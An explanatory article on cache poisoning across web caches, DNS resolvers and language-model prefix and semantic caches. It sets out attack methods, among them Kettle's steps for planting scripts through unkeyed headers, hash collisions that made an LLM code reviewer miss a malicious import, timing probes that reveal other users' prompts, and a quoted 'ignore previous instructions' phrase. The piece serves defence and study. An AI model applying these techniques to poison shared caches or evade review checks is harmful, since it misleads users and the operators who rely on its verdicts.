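# Cache poisoning in shared caches, from web caches to stored language-model state

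## How shared caches work and what they assume

A cache stores earlier results so that a system does not have to produce them again. Browsers keep copies of images, and websites keep copies of finished pages on machines close to their visitors. Some caches serve one person, but a *shared cache* serves many, so a result that the system computed for one user can answer another user's request. Most large internet services depend on shared caches, as do the services that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. In cache poisoning, an attacker exploits this sharing by getting a wrong entry into the cache so that other people receive it. How far the attack can reach depends on how the cache matches one request to another.

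### A table with two columns

A cache is in effect a table that maps *cache keys* to *cached values*. When a request arrives, the cache computes a key from it and looks for that key in the table. If the key is there, the request is a *hit* and the cache returns the stored value to the user. If the key is missing, the request is a *miss* and the cache passes it to the *origin*, the system that computes the answer. The cache then returns that answer to the user and usually stores a copy under the key.

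Most entries in the table expire after a set lifetime. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the internet standard for web caches, calls a stored response "fresh" until its age reaches that lifetime and "stale" afterwards. A cache normally checks a stale response with the origin before using it again. The table also has a limited size, and when it fills up, the cache evicts an entry, often the one that has gone unused for longest.

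Suppose two travellers, Ana and Ben, use a railway company's website, and the cache key is the request method plus the web address. At 9:00 Ana opens the timetable page. The cache is empty, so her request goes to the origin, which takes 300 milliseconds to build the page and marks it as good for ten minutes. The cache stores it. At 9:04 Ben opens the same address. His request produces the same key, so the cache returns the page in 10 milliseconds without contacting the origin. At 9:11 Ana reloads the page. The entry is now eleven minutes old, so the cache contacts the origin again.

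### Same key, same answer

At no point did the cache check that the stored page was the right page for Ben. It compared two keys. Every cache rests on the assumption that two requests with the same cache key deserve the same answer. If k(r) is the key of a request r, and f(r) is the answer the origin would give, the assumption is that

k(r₁) = k(r₂) implies f(r₁) ≈ f(r₂).

Language-model software computes a cache key from a string of bytes. According to *Cache Me, Catch You*, a 2026 study by Wu, Ying and colleagues of caches in such software, two inputs should produce the same string only if they mean the same thing. *Hit validity* means that a stored answer is correct and complete for the new request. An ordinary lookup does not check this, so the designer has to ensure it beforehand by choosing the key well.

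It is easy to choose the wrong cache key. Suppose the railway site also reads the language preference that browsers send, and Ana's browser is set to German. The origin builds a German page, the cache stores it under the address alone, and Ben, who reads only English, gets German. This happens without any attack because the language preference is an *unkeyed input*, a part of the request that affects the answer but not the cache key. To prevent this, the origin can add a Vary header to its response, naming the parts of the request that must also match before a web cache reuses it.

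Putting the whole request into the key would be safe, but the cache would then save almost nothing. Suppose 10,000 people open the timetable within ten minutes. If the key is the address alone, the origin builds the page once. If the key also includes the language and the site has twenty languages, the origin builds at most twenty pages. If the key includes a cookie unique to each visitor, it builds 10,000. The average time per request is c + (1 − h)C, where c is the time a lookup takes, C is the time needed to get a response from the origin, and h is the share of requests that hit. With the railway's figures, the average is 160 milliseconds at a hit ratio of 50%, 40 at 90%, and 13 at 99%.

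So designers are under constant pressure to leave out whatever seems not to matter, and web keys are short. Under the standard, the key includes at least the method and the address, but Fielding and colleagues note that many caches use only the address because they store responses to only one kind of request. *Web cache poisoning*, a guide by the web-security company PortSwigger, describes the typical key as the first line of the request plus the host name. Designers can also raise the hit ratio by loosening the key so that similar requests count as the same.

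### Four shared caches

| Shared cache | Cache key | Cached value | Who can cause a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web cache of a content-delivery network | Web address, sometimes with a few other parts of the request | A page, script or image | Any visitor whose request misses |
| DNS resolver | A domain name and a type of record | The record, such as a server's numerical address | Any client asking for a name that is not stored; the reply comes from another server |
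| Prefix cache | The exact opening of a prompt | The model's intermediate results for that opening | Any user whose prompt the model processes |
| Semantic cache | A list of numbers representing the meaning of a question | A finished answer | Any user whose question has no close match |

A content-delivery network is a company's worldwide set of servers that websites hire to keep copies of their pages near visitors. The HTTP caching standard forbids shared caches like these from storing a response that the origin, the website's own server, marked as private. They also must not store the response to a request that carried login credentials in its Authorization header, unless the response explicitly allows it. For the responses a cache may store, the visitor chooses the request and the origin supplies the content.

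The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A laptop sends its query to a resolver, typically run by an internet provider or an employer. The resolver queries the servers responsible for that name, stores the reply for the lifetime stated in the record, and returns it to any other client that asks for the same name. The reply arrives over the open internet from a machine the resolver's operator does not control, so the resolver has to decide whether to accept it.

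The other two caches need some background on language models.

### Tokens, attention and KV state

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and generates its answer one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an *attention* step, which brings information from earlier tokens into the computation for the current one.

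For each token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far (including its own), turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. For token i,

outputᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where q, k and v are the query, key and value and d is the length of the key. A token's query serves once. Its key and value come up again for every token that follows, so the system keeps them in memory. These stored attention keys and values are the *KV state*.

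The word "key" has three uses here. An attention key is one of the lists of numbers just described and is part of the cached value. A cache key is what the system uses to find an entry. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching also describes a "prompt_cache_key", a label that customers can supply to keep groups of requests apart. From here on, "cache key" always has the lookup meaning, and attention keys appear only in the term "KV state".

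Producing KV state for a long prompt takes a lot of computation because attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token. A prompt of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons each time the attention step runs, or about five billion for 100,000 tokens. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) accordingly describes the computation needed to rebuild a lost prefix as quadratic in its length. The KV state is also large. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, put it at roughly 27 gigabytes for a 100,000-token prompt on one model, MiniMax-M2.5, or about 270 kilobytes per token.

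### Prefix caches

Many prompts begin with the same text. A company puts the same instructions, the *system prompt*, at the start of every conversation, and each new turn in a chat repeats all the earlier turns. A *prefix cache* keeps the KV state after a request finishes and reuses it when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens.

The match has to be exact because, from the second layer on, each token's key and value depend on an output that already mixes in the tokens before it. The same sentence therefore has a different KV state after a different beginning. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) states that reuse is safe if and only if the entire preceding sequence matches. Prefix caches have a sounder basis than the other caches because the same model given the same tokens should compute the same state, apart from rounding. The designer still has to include everything that affects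 the state in the cache key. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page in the vLLM documentation, describes one example. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, an image in a prompt appears as a row of identical placeholder tokens. Two different images would therefore produce the same cache key, so vLLM adds a fingerprint of the image to the key.

vLLM stores KV state in blocks of a fixed number of tokens and looks blocks up by a hash, a short number computed from the tokens. Only full blocks count. With blocks of four, a 14-token prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one reuses eight. A block enters the table as soon as it is full, whether its tokens came from the user or from the model's own answer. When memory runs short the least recently used block goes first, and among the blocks of one finished request the last goes first, because fewer future prompts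 will share so long an opening.

The operator determines which requests can reuse which cache entries. In vLLM, all requests share one pool unless they carry a *cache salt*, a value mixed into the cache key so that only requests with the same value can match. OpenAI does not share caches between customer organizations. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Anthropic doesn't either, and on its own platform it also separates the workspaces within an organization. But one organization may run an application that serves thousands of strangers, who share a cache unless they are separated further.

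Operators accept this because it saves money. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write a prefix and, on most of its recent models, a tenth of that normal price to read it. Sending the same prefix in ten requests then costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of 10 times. On Claude Fable 5.2, a cached read costs a fortieth of the normal price. OpenAI turns caching on by default for supported models, and Anthropic offers it on every active Claude model.

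Coding agents, which call a model again after every step of a task, gain the most. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The prefix cache supplied 95.7% of all input tokens. The median step read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214. These were the researchers' own working sessions, so the figure describes heavy users. Reuse is less consistent in general traffic. Nixon and colleagues studied 6.1 billion requests to a commercial platform over a year, with cache data for the final two months, and found that most requests reused either nearly all of their prompt or almost none of it. They also cite earlier work in which hits between different users were rare. Users mostly reuse their own state, and the text that different users are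 most likely to share is a system prompt.

### Embeddings and semantic caches

A prefix cache saves the work of reading a prompt, but the model still writes a new answer. A *semantic cache* returns a stored answer without running the model when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how do I reset my password?" and "forgot login credentials", which should return the same answer.

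To measure similarity, the cache sends each question through an embedding model, a small neural network that turns text into a vector, or list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths, which is written a·b / (|a||b|). For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. If the best match in the store scores above a threshold, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the language model answers, and the cache stores the new question and answer.

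A lower threshold makes the key looser. AWS's *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache* reports a test by Amazon's cloud business on 63,796 chatbot questions, which cost $49.50 a day to answer with no cache. At a threshold of 0.99, 23.5% of questions hit, the daily cost fell to $41.70, and 92.1% of the cached answers were right for the question. At 0.50, 94.3% hit, the daily cost was $5.90, and accuracy was 87.5%. Because the lower threshold produced four times as many hits, by these figures the number of wrong answers served rose from about 1,200 to about 7,500, or nearly one for every eight questions asked. AWS sells the product, and the public dataset it used includes paraphrased versions of the questions, so ordinary traffic would probably hit less often. AWS also gives no accuracy figure for fresh answers, so some of the errors may come from the model rather than the cache.

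A similarity threshold is only meaningful for a particular embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compared two models. With one, randomly paired questions had an average cosine similarity of about 0, and 0.55 was a workable threshold. With the other, random pairs averaged between 0.69 and 0.76, so at 0.55 practically any question would have matched any other. The direction of the scale also varies. In Microsoft's Azure semantic cache, a lower threshold is stricter. Microsoft's sample configuration keeps each subscription's entries separate but leaves system messages out of the comparison, so they are an unkeyed input whenever they affect the answer.

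Baral and colleagues, most of them at Redis, a database company with its own semantic cache, cite estimates that about a third of web searches and of chatbot queries repeat or resemble earlier ones. Wu and colleagues list Google, Microsoft Azure, AWS and Alibaba Cloud among the companies that implement and recommend semantic caches. But it is much less clear than for prefix caches how many customers have turned the feature on and how much of their traffic it answers.

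## What cache poisoning is and what it is not

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes cache poisoning as an attack that "places incorrect or harmful material in cache". Fielding and colleagues add that a cache extends the attacker's reach because it can send one bad response to many users. Neither description defines "incorrect", which is a problem for shared caches because the same stored page can be right for one user and wrong for another.

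A stricter definition has four conditions. An attacker has poisoned a shared cache when all of them hold:

1. Influence: the attacker shaped a value that the cache stored.
2. Match: a legitimate request, meaning one whose answer somebody other than the attacker relies on, matches the cache key of that entry.
3. Wrongness: the value is not a valid answer to that request.
4. Survival: the request arrives while the entry is still in the cache.

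### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose the railway site builds the "buy tickets" link on its timetable page from a header in the request, while the cache key is still only the method and the address. Carla, an attacker, requests the timetable at 9:00 with the name of her own site in that header. The origin builds a page whose link leads to Carla's site, and the cache stores it for ten minutes. Ben opens the timetable at 9:04, follows the link and types his card number into a fake payment form.

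If a programmer had mistyped the link, Ben would still have landed on the wrong site, but without an attacker's influence this would only be a bug. The origin can remove the match by naming the header in Vary. Carla's page then stays in the cache, but the cache serves it only to requests with the same header value, which only Carla sends. If the origin ignores the header, the cached page isn't wrong, because Carla's request produces exactly the page Ben should get. If nobody else opens the timetable before 9:10, the entry goes stale without harming anyone.

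A poisoned entry's survival is a matter of degree. If matching requests arrive at random at an average rate λ and the entry lasts for time T, the expected number of victims is λT, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λT). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, report that Alibaba Cloud's semantic cache keeps an entry for only ten seconds by default. With that default, a planted answer has about a 15% chance of reaching anyone if other users ask a matching question once a minute on average, and reaches about ten people if they ask once a second.

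Popular entries are therefore more useful to an attacker but harder to replace, because a legitimate copy is nearly always cached already. With 10,000 visitors in ten minutes, about 17 requests arrive each second. If Carla sends one request a second, hers will be the first after an expiry about one time in eighteen, or once every three hours. Every visitor then gets her page for ten minutes. She can improve those odds because the HTTP standard requires a cache to include a stored response's age when serving it, which often lets her work out when the entry will expire.

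Wu, Wang and colleagues list four tasks for an attacker who wants to poison a semantic cache. The attacker has to get the model to produce the chosen answer, word the question so that it lies close to the target question, overcome interference from other users' entries, and keep the planted entry in place. Another user's entry can interfere by answering the attacker's own question, so that the cache stores nothing new, or by lying closer to the victim's question than the planted entry does, so that the cache returns it instead. The paper argues that an entry that works only occasionally is enough for misinformation or advertising.

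### From request to key to value

Wu, Ying and colleagues describe the path from a request to a stored value in two lines:

k = H(S(d, m), id)

v = F(k′ := R(k, K), V)

When a user sends a picture to a language model, the data d are its pixel values, and the metadata m are facts that the pixel values alone do not contain, such as width and height. S serialises the two into one string of bytes. The optional id is a namespace, typically the name of a tenant (a customer or user group that shares the service with others). H turns the string and the namespace into the cache key k. R searches K, the set of keys already in the cache, for a key k′ that matches k. F then fetches the value v that belongs to k′ from V, the set of stored values. In a prefix cache, H is a hash function and R returns only an identical key. In a semantic cache, H is an embedding model and R returns the nearest key whose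 similarity to k is above the threshold.

From this they derive four design rules:

- Sound serialisation: S(d₁, m₁) = S(d₂, m₂) implies d₁ ≃ d₂. The sign ≃ stands for "means the same as". A picture of 2 by 6 pixels and one of 3 by 4 can consist of the same twelve values in the same order, so a serialiser that drops width and height breaks this rule.
- Separate namespaces: id₁ ≠ id₂ implies k₁ ≠ k₂. Requests from different tenants never share a key.
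- Collision resistance: for any two different strings x₁ and x₂, Pr[H(x₁) = H(x₂)] ≤ negl, where "negl" stands for a probability too small to matter in practice.
- Safe retrieval: k ∈ K and k_query ≃ k. The cache returns a value only if its key is in the store and matches the key of the query, exactly or by similarity, without breaking the other rules.

The namespace rule works only where R requires identical keys. Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache* that a salt cannot make two embeddings less similar, so the operator of a semantic cache has to divide the store between tenants.

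The rules also assume that d and m contain everything that shapes the answer. Some newer systems reuse the KV state of a text chunk wherever the chunk appears, whatever came before it. Two copies of the chunk have identical tokens, so serialisation is sound, but their KV states differ with the preceding text. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this kind of reuse. No rule restricts who may write to V, and F returns whatever it finds under k′. MITRE's entry covers this gap by listing as a prerequisite that the application trusts the cached value and cannot detect an illicit change to it.

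In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the queries a cache accepts for a stored entry from the queries for which the stored answer is valid. If the entry for "What is the tallest mountain in the Alps?" holds "the Matterhorn", that question is in the accepted set but not in the valid set, because the right answer is Mont Blanc. They wrote this for semantic caches, but it applies to any cache, since the accepted set in an exact cache is all requests with the same key. A poisoning attack succeeds by getting legitimate requests into the accepted set of an entry that is not valid for them.

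### Four causes

A request can end up there in four ways, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

A left-out, or unkeyed, input affects the answer but is not part of the cache key, like Carla's header or Ana's language preference. Operators sometimes leave inputs out on purpose. For example, they may drop the parameters that advertisers add to web addresses, because including them in the key lowers the hit ratio. In position-independent reuse, the key leaves out the earlier text. The remedy is to add the input to the key or stop it from affecting the answer.

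*Merged requests.* Here the difference between two requests does enter the computation, but the serialisation S or the hash function H loses it. A web cache may normalise its keys by rewriting different spellings of an address into one standard form, even though the origin still treats them as different. It may also join the parts of a key without marking where each part ends, so that "ab" followed by "c" gives the same string as "a" followed by "bc". Kettle (2020), in *Web Cache Entanglement*, lists both among the ways a seemingly safe key becomes exploitable. In language-model caches, a weak hash function also merges different requests, and Wu, Ying and colleagues produced working collisions with trivial effort. The designer has to repair the serialisation or replace the hash function.

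In *similarity matching*, the two keys differ and R accepts the match anyway. The cache is designed to do this, so no component has malfunctioned. Zhang, Yao and colleagues show that tuning the threshold cannot fully solve the problem, because a question that needs a different answer can score higher than one that the stored answer fits. Any threshold that admits the good match then admits the bad one too. The cache needs evidence beyond the similarity score, such as a check of the stored answer against the new question.

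In poisoning by an unauthenticated or altered value, the key is right for the request, but the wrong party wrote the value or changed it afterwards. In MITRE's example, an attacker floods a DNS resolver with forged replies before the true reply arrives, and the resolver stores the false address under the correct name. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also cite attacks that overwrite KV state already in memory, which require system access that ordinary users do not have. To prevent either kind of attack, the cache has to check where a value came from and whether it has changed since, because a better key does not help.

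### Attacks that resemble it

People most often confuse poisoning with web cache deception, partly because both exploit a disagreement between cache and origin. In web cache deception, however, the attacker wants to read private data rather than plant content. PortSwigger's *Web cache deception* describes the steps. The attacker takes the address of a page with private data, such as an account profile, appends a made-up file name ending in `.css`, and persuades a logged-in victim to open the link. The origin ignores the added file name and returns the victim's profile. The cache treats the response as a style sheet because of the ending and stores it. The attacker then opens the same address and receives the victim's profile.

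This can happen despite the HTTP standard's ban on storing private responses. Golinelli, Onarlioglu and Crispo (2026) note in *Web Cache Overflow* that popular cache products let operators ignore the origin's instructions and apply their own rules, because those instructions are hard to keep up to date across a large site. Fielding and colleagues warn that even a response that sets a cookie can be cacheable.

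*Cached and Confused* (Mirheidari, Crispo and Arshad, 2019) traces the attack to 2017 and identifies sites where it exposed private data and login tokens. A later variant involves the request method. Websites often send private data only in reply to POST requests, and caches rarely store those replies. *When POST Becomes GET* (2026) describes how this protection fails if the same page also answers GET requests.

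Web cache deception can also affect AI services. In March 2023 OpenAI fixed such a flaw in ChatGPT that bug hunter Gal Nagli had reported, according to Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT*. A link with a style-sheet ending could have led the cache to store a victim's name, email address and access token, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT*.

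Under the four conditions, deception is not poisoning, because the request that hits is the attacker's own and nobody else relies on the answer. The underlying flaw is still an input left out of the key, in this case the visitor's login, which affects the page. In deception, the victim fills the cache and the attacker reads from it, the reverse of what happens with Carla's header.

Timing attacks are also used to learn secrets, but they leave every cache entry correct. Because a hit is faster than a miss, the response time reveals whether somebody has recently sent the same text. Addagada tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a prompt with a 2,119-token shared prefix. The first token of the answer arrived after 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. An attacker who shares the cache can send guesses at what others have sent and keep the ones that get fast responses.

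Guessing free text is hopeless when the cache matches blocks of 16 tokens, since a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ different blocks. But many business prompts are templates with one unknown field. If the attacker knows the template and the field is an eight-digit account number, there are at most 10⁸ candidates, and checking whether one of them is in the cache takes a single request. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing signal is strongest with long prefixes, large models and slower hardware, and that it fades under heavy load, when queueing delays hide it. In a prefix cache, a separate cache salt for each user prevents both this probing and the poisoning of one user's entries by another, which is probably one reason people lump the two attacks together.

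An attacker can also flood a cache to make it useless. Golinelli and colleagues study *imprecise* keys, which include parts of the request that do not affect the answer, rather than leaving out parts that do. If the key is the full web address, an attacker can append junk parameters to the address of one picture and make the cache store thousands of copies, which push out everything else. Golinelli and colleagues reproduced the effect on five caching programs. All the copies are correct, so the cache is slow but not poisoned. A flood can also help with poisoning by evicting the correct copy of a popular entry, so that the attacker can try to store a malicious one in its place.

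The effect on the user does not determine whether an attack is cache poisoning either. Wu, Wang and colleagues give a stored refusal to help plan a trip to the United States as one example of a poisoned answer. Everyone who asks a similar question is turned away, much as in a flood, but this is poisoning because the cause is a wrong entry that matches their request.

Poisoned documents and agent memories are closer to cache poisoning. Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and puts them into the prompt. Agents similarly save notes and reread them later. An attacker who plants a document or note influences stored content that later requests retrieve, but the model still processes that content along with the rest of the prompt before it answers. A semantic cache returns the stored answer directly. Zhang,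 Yao and colleagues consider cache poisoning more severe for this reason, since no model processes the stored answer and could detect a problem. According to Wu, Ying and colleagues, corrupting a document collection also typically requires permission to add or change documents, whereas an attacker can write to the cache by asking ordinary questions.

The boundary is not always clear. Semantic caches can store retrieved documents and agents' actions as well as answers. If a planted document leads the model to give a false answer, and the cache keeps that answer for the next user, the attacker has poisoned the cache through the document.

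In training-data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, so the damage is in the model's weights. The fix is a good way to tell these kinds of poisoning apart. Emptying the cache removes a poisoned entry, but a corrupted document remains until someone removes it, and corrupted weights remain until someone retrains or replaces the model.

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stress that this hostile text has to be in the victim's input, either in the victim's own question or in material the system adds to it. The victim of a poisoned cache may send a clean prompt, and a filter that inspects it will find nothing. The attacker's prompt may look innocent too. Someone who injects instructions controls only part of a prompt and has to override the rest, which produces suspicious phrases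 such as "ignore previous instructions". Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that a cache poisoner writes the whole prompt and can ask directly for the desired text.

### Hard cases

When Ben received Ana's German timetable, his request matched an entry that was still in the cache, and the page was wrong for him. Only an attacker's influence was missing, so it was an accident. The cache cannot distinguish an accident from an attack because the request header doesn't reveal the sender's intentions. Complaints about wrong pages may therefore point to a hole that an attacker could use. A cache with no accidental wrong hits in its logs may still be vulnerable, because ordinary users rarely send the strange requests that an attacker would construct.

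An out-of-date answer is not in itself poisoning. If the railway changes a platform at 9:05 and Ben sees the old one at 9:06, the page was correct when the cache stored it, and the origin had declared it good for ten minutes. Caches may even serve stale responses in some circumstances when they cannot reach the origin. Staleness becomes poisoning if an attacker causes it, for example by getting a withdrawn DNS record stored again with a new lifetime, because the attacker has then shaped the entry, even though the record was once genuine.

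Some attackers plant an entry for their own later request. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested this on a language model that reviewed code. When they submitted a file that imported a malicious package, the model flagged it. When they first submitted a harmless file whose cache key collided with that of the malicious one, the model reused the harmless file's state and did not flag the malicious file. This is poisoning even though both submissions came from the attacker, because the operator relies on the verdict and receives a wrong one. If nobody else used the corrupted answers, the attacker would harm no one.

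A related attack falls outside the definition. Wu, Ying and colleagues also made a malicious block of a prompt collide with an earlier block of the same prompt, so that the model skipped the malicious block's actual content. If the earlier block is part of the operator's own system prompt, the stored entry is correct, and the attacker has crafted only the request that wrongly hits it. Evasion would be a better name for this, although they group it with their poisoning attacks. A collision-resistant hash function also prevents it.

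A poisoned entry must be wrong, so a planted entry that happens to be correct does not count. Suppose an attacker forges a DNS reply that contains the correct address. Users reach the right server, but the resolver has still accepted a record from someone with no right to issue it. If the site moves to a new server before the record expires, the entry becomes wrong without any further action by the attacker.

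Cache poisoning is harder to define for language models, because an answer can be true without answering the question. For example, someone who asks for the best VR headset might get an accurate description of one obscure brand. Wu, Ying and colleagues hold the service provider to a stricter standard, under which each response must reflect an uncontaminated run of the model. Any planted answer breaches that standard, even if it is true. The standard is safer for operators because they can trace where an entry came from more easily than they can judge whether every answer is right.

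## Web caches: inputs the key leaves out and requests read two ways

Carla's attack on the timetable page works only if the origin uses a part of the request that the cache key leaves out. Web developers long treated this weakness as a theoretical risk. In 2018, *Practical Web Cache Poisoning* by Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, showed how to find it routinely. Kettle tested only organizations that welcome security researchers, and the examples included Red Hat's home page, a US government data portal and a service inside the Firefox browser. Two years later Kettle studied the parts of the request that the key does include, and found that caches and origins often interpret them differently.

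### Finding an input and getting the result stored

Kettle's 2018 method starts with a search for unkeyed inputs. The parameters in a web address are visible, but the headers a site responds to usually are not, so Kettle wrote Param Miner, a program that sends requests with guessed header and cookie names and checks whether the response changes. To improve the guesses, Kettle collected header names from the 20,000 most popular GitHub projects written in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

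A cached page would hide a header's effect, since a request answered from the cache never reaches the origin. Param Miner avoids this by adding a parameter with an unusual value to each address, which gives the request its own cache key. This parameter, called a cache buster, also keeps test responses from reaching ordinary visitors, who don't request that address.

The next step is to work out how much damage the input can do. Some inputs control where a link leads or which server a script comes from. In the worst case, the attacker can insert code into the page, which is called cross-site scripting. The visitor's browser then runs the code as though it came from the site, so the code can read what the visitor types and act in the visitor's account.

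The last step is to get the altered response stored. The attacker may have to work out which responses the cache stores, since this can depend on file extension, content type, path, status code or response headers. On one site, the first page Kettle tried was marked private, and Cloudflare, the content-delivery network in front of the site, did not store it. A more popular page there allowed caching, but Cloudflare did not store that either until Kettle sent back the session cookie that the site had just issued.

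The attacker's request must also miss the cache. Kettle found a flaw on the website of Unity, a maker of game-development software, where the response headers gave the stored copy's age as 174 seconds and its lifetime as 1,800. An attacker could therefore wait the remaining 1,626 seconds, about 27 minutes, and send a single request when the copy expired.

### The Red Hat example in full

Many websites sit behind a proxy, a server that receives visitors' requests and passes them on to the origin server. The origin may then not receive the host name the visitor typed, which it needs to build links. Proxies therefore add an X-Forwarded-Host header containing that name. Browsers do not send this header, but anyone can add it to a request by hand.

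Kettle requested Red Hat's English home page with the X-Forwarded-Host header set to "canary", a word chosen because it would be easy to spot. Red Hat's site used the header to build the address of the preview image that social networks show when somebody shares a link, so that address in the returned page began with `https://canary/`.

Kettle then replaced the word with text that closed the image tag early and started a script. The site copied the text into the page without neutralising it, so the page contained a working script. To check whether a cache had stored the page, Kettle sent the request again without the header, and the response still contained the script. Finally, Kettle opened the address in a browser on a different machine.

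| | Attacker's request | Next visitor's request |
|---|---|---|
| Address | www.redhat.com/en | www.redhat.com/en |
| X-Forwarded-Host | Text containing a script | Absent |
| Cache key | Host name and path | The same host name and path |
| Source of the response | Origin, after a miss | Cache, after a hit |
| Page received | Home page with the script | Home page with the script |

The visitor in the right-hand column types a correct address into a clean browser and receives the attacker's code from the real Red Hat site. In the actual test, Kettle added an extra parameter to the address so that no real visitor's request would match the cached entry. An attacker would leave that parameter out.

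Red Hat's response included the instruction "no-cache". Under the HTTP standard, a cache may store such a response but must check with the origin before each reuse. Akamai, the content-delivery network in front of the site, served the stored copy without checking. Kettle advises testers to ignore such headers and try to poison the cache anyway.

Without a cache, the flaw would have been harmless. An attacker has no reliable way to make someone else's browser send a custom header to another site, so only the attacker could have received the altered page. Kettle suspects such bugs were so easy to find because nobody had had a reason to fix them.

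### Beyond a single page

Kettle found that the same header could be used to attack Firefox. The browser regularly fetched a list of "recipes", instructions that let Mozilla install extensions silently for research and marketing. Mozilla's server built the links in that list from X-Forwarded-Host, and a cache stored the result. An attacker could have redirected tens of millions of browsers to a server of their choice. Mozilla signed the recipes cryptographically, so the attacker could not have written new ones. But old recipes still had valid signatures, so an attacker could have replayed one that installed an extension with a known security hole. Mozilla fixed the flaw within a day.

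Other inputs change which page the origin returns. Some PHP applications accept a header called X-Original-URL that overrides the path in the request. Kettle could request Unity's education page with this header set to a different path, and the cache stored the wrong page under the education page's key. The attacker injects no code, since every page involved is genuine.

This kind of misrouting is more serious on platforms that host many customers. HubSpot, which hosts company websites, let the X-Forwarded-Host header override the host name the visitor had requested. Kettle could therefore sign up as a customer, put a script on a HubSpot page and have HubSpot return that page for requests to goodhire.com, another customer's site. Cloudflare cached the response and served it to later visitors.

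Content-delivery networks limit the damage a little because they keep separate caches in different places. In one test, Kettle had poisoned one Cloudflare cache, but Facebook reached the target site through another, in Atlanta. However, a rented server in Atlanta cost only $2 a month, and Kettle later found that an attacker could reach many distant caches from home by sending requests directly to their IP addresses.

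### Keying the header, removing it or caching less

If Red Hat's site had named X-Forwarded-Host in Vary, which in effect adds it to the cache key, the cache would have served the altered page only to requests with the same value for that header. This works only if developers know that the header matters, and often they don't. Drupal, a widely used system for managing websites, supported X-Original-URL because it relied on the Symfony framework, which had taken the code from another framework, Zend. The three projects removed the feature together in August 2018.

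Caches also have to obey Vary, and Kettle found in 2018 that Cloudflare ignored it. Even when a cache obeys Vary, an attacker can still poison one variant at a time. On a site that listed the browser's name in Vary, Kettle's altered page reached only users of Firefox 60. An attacker could repeat the request for each popular browser, or use a rare one to target a single person or avoid being noticed by the site's monitoring team.

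In July 2025 the maintainers of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, published an advisory on a cache-poisoning flaw, CVE-2025-49005. Request headers determine whether a Next.js address returns a full page or a stream of data for updating a page already on screen. Some versions omitted the Vary header that would have kept the two responses separate in caches. If a site used a content-delivery network whose cache key did not distinguish them, visitors who wanted the page could receive the raw data instead. Version 15.3.3 fixed the flaw.

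Adding every input to the key is also unsafe, since a key that includes too much lets an attacker flood the cache. Golinelli and colleagues give the example of a site that keys on a "lang" parameter for the visitor's language. If the site accepts any text as a language and the cache stores error pages, an attacker can fill the cache with copies of one "not found" page under thousands of invented languages. The attacker can avoid downloading the copies by sending HTTP HEAD requests, which ask only for the headers. Keying an input is therefore safe only if the site also checks its value.

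Instead of adding a header to the cache key, an operator can strip it before the request reaches the origin. This doesn't reduce cache hits, and it works even if the application mishandles the header. But it again requires a complete list. A rule that removes X-Forwarded-Host leaves X-Host in place, and X-Host was the header that worked on Unity's site. Kettle therefore recommends testing every page for hidden inputs and, ideally, disabling them in the application.

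Caching only static files removes most of the opportunity for poisoning, since a file that is identical for everyone can't contain an attacker's input. But some files that look static aren't. On one site, Kettle found a style sheet that copied part of its own address into an instruction to load another file. A cache rule based on the `.css` ending would have treated it as static, and one poisoned copy would have affected every page that used it. The most robust fix Kettle gives is to switch caching off. That's unrealistic for a busy site, but it may suit owners who use a content-delivery network only for encryption or protection against floods of traffic, and who have caching because it is on by default.

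### When the cache edits the key

Nearly every cache key contains the host name and the address. If caches copied these into the key unchanged, an attacker could not use them for poisoning, because the poisoned response would reach only victims who sent the same host name and address as the attacker. Kettle reported in 2020 that many caches edit them before adding them to the key.

The cache computes its key from g(r), an edited copy of the request r, but forwards r itself to the origin. Two requests then share an entry whenever g(r₁) = g(r₂), even if the origin's answers f(r₁) and f(r₂) differ. To find such edits, Kettle sent pairs of slightly different requests and checked whether the second one hit the cache. This requires a page that the cache stores and some sign of whether a response came from the cache, such as a header or the response time.

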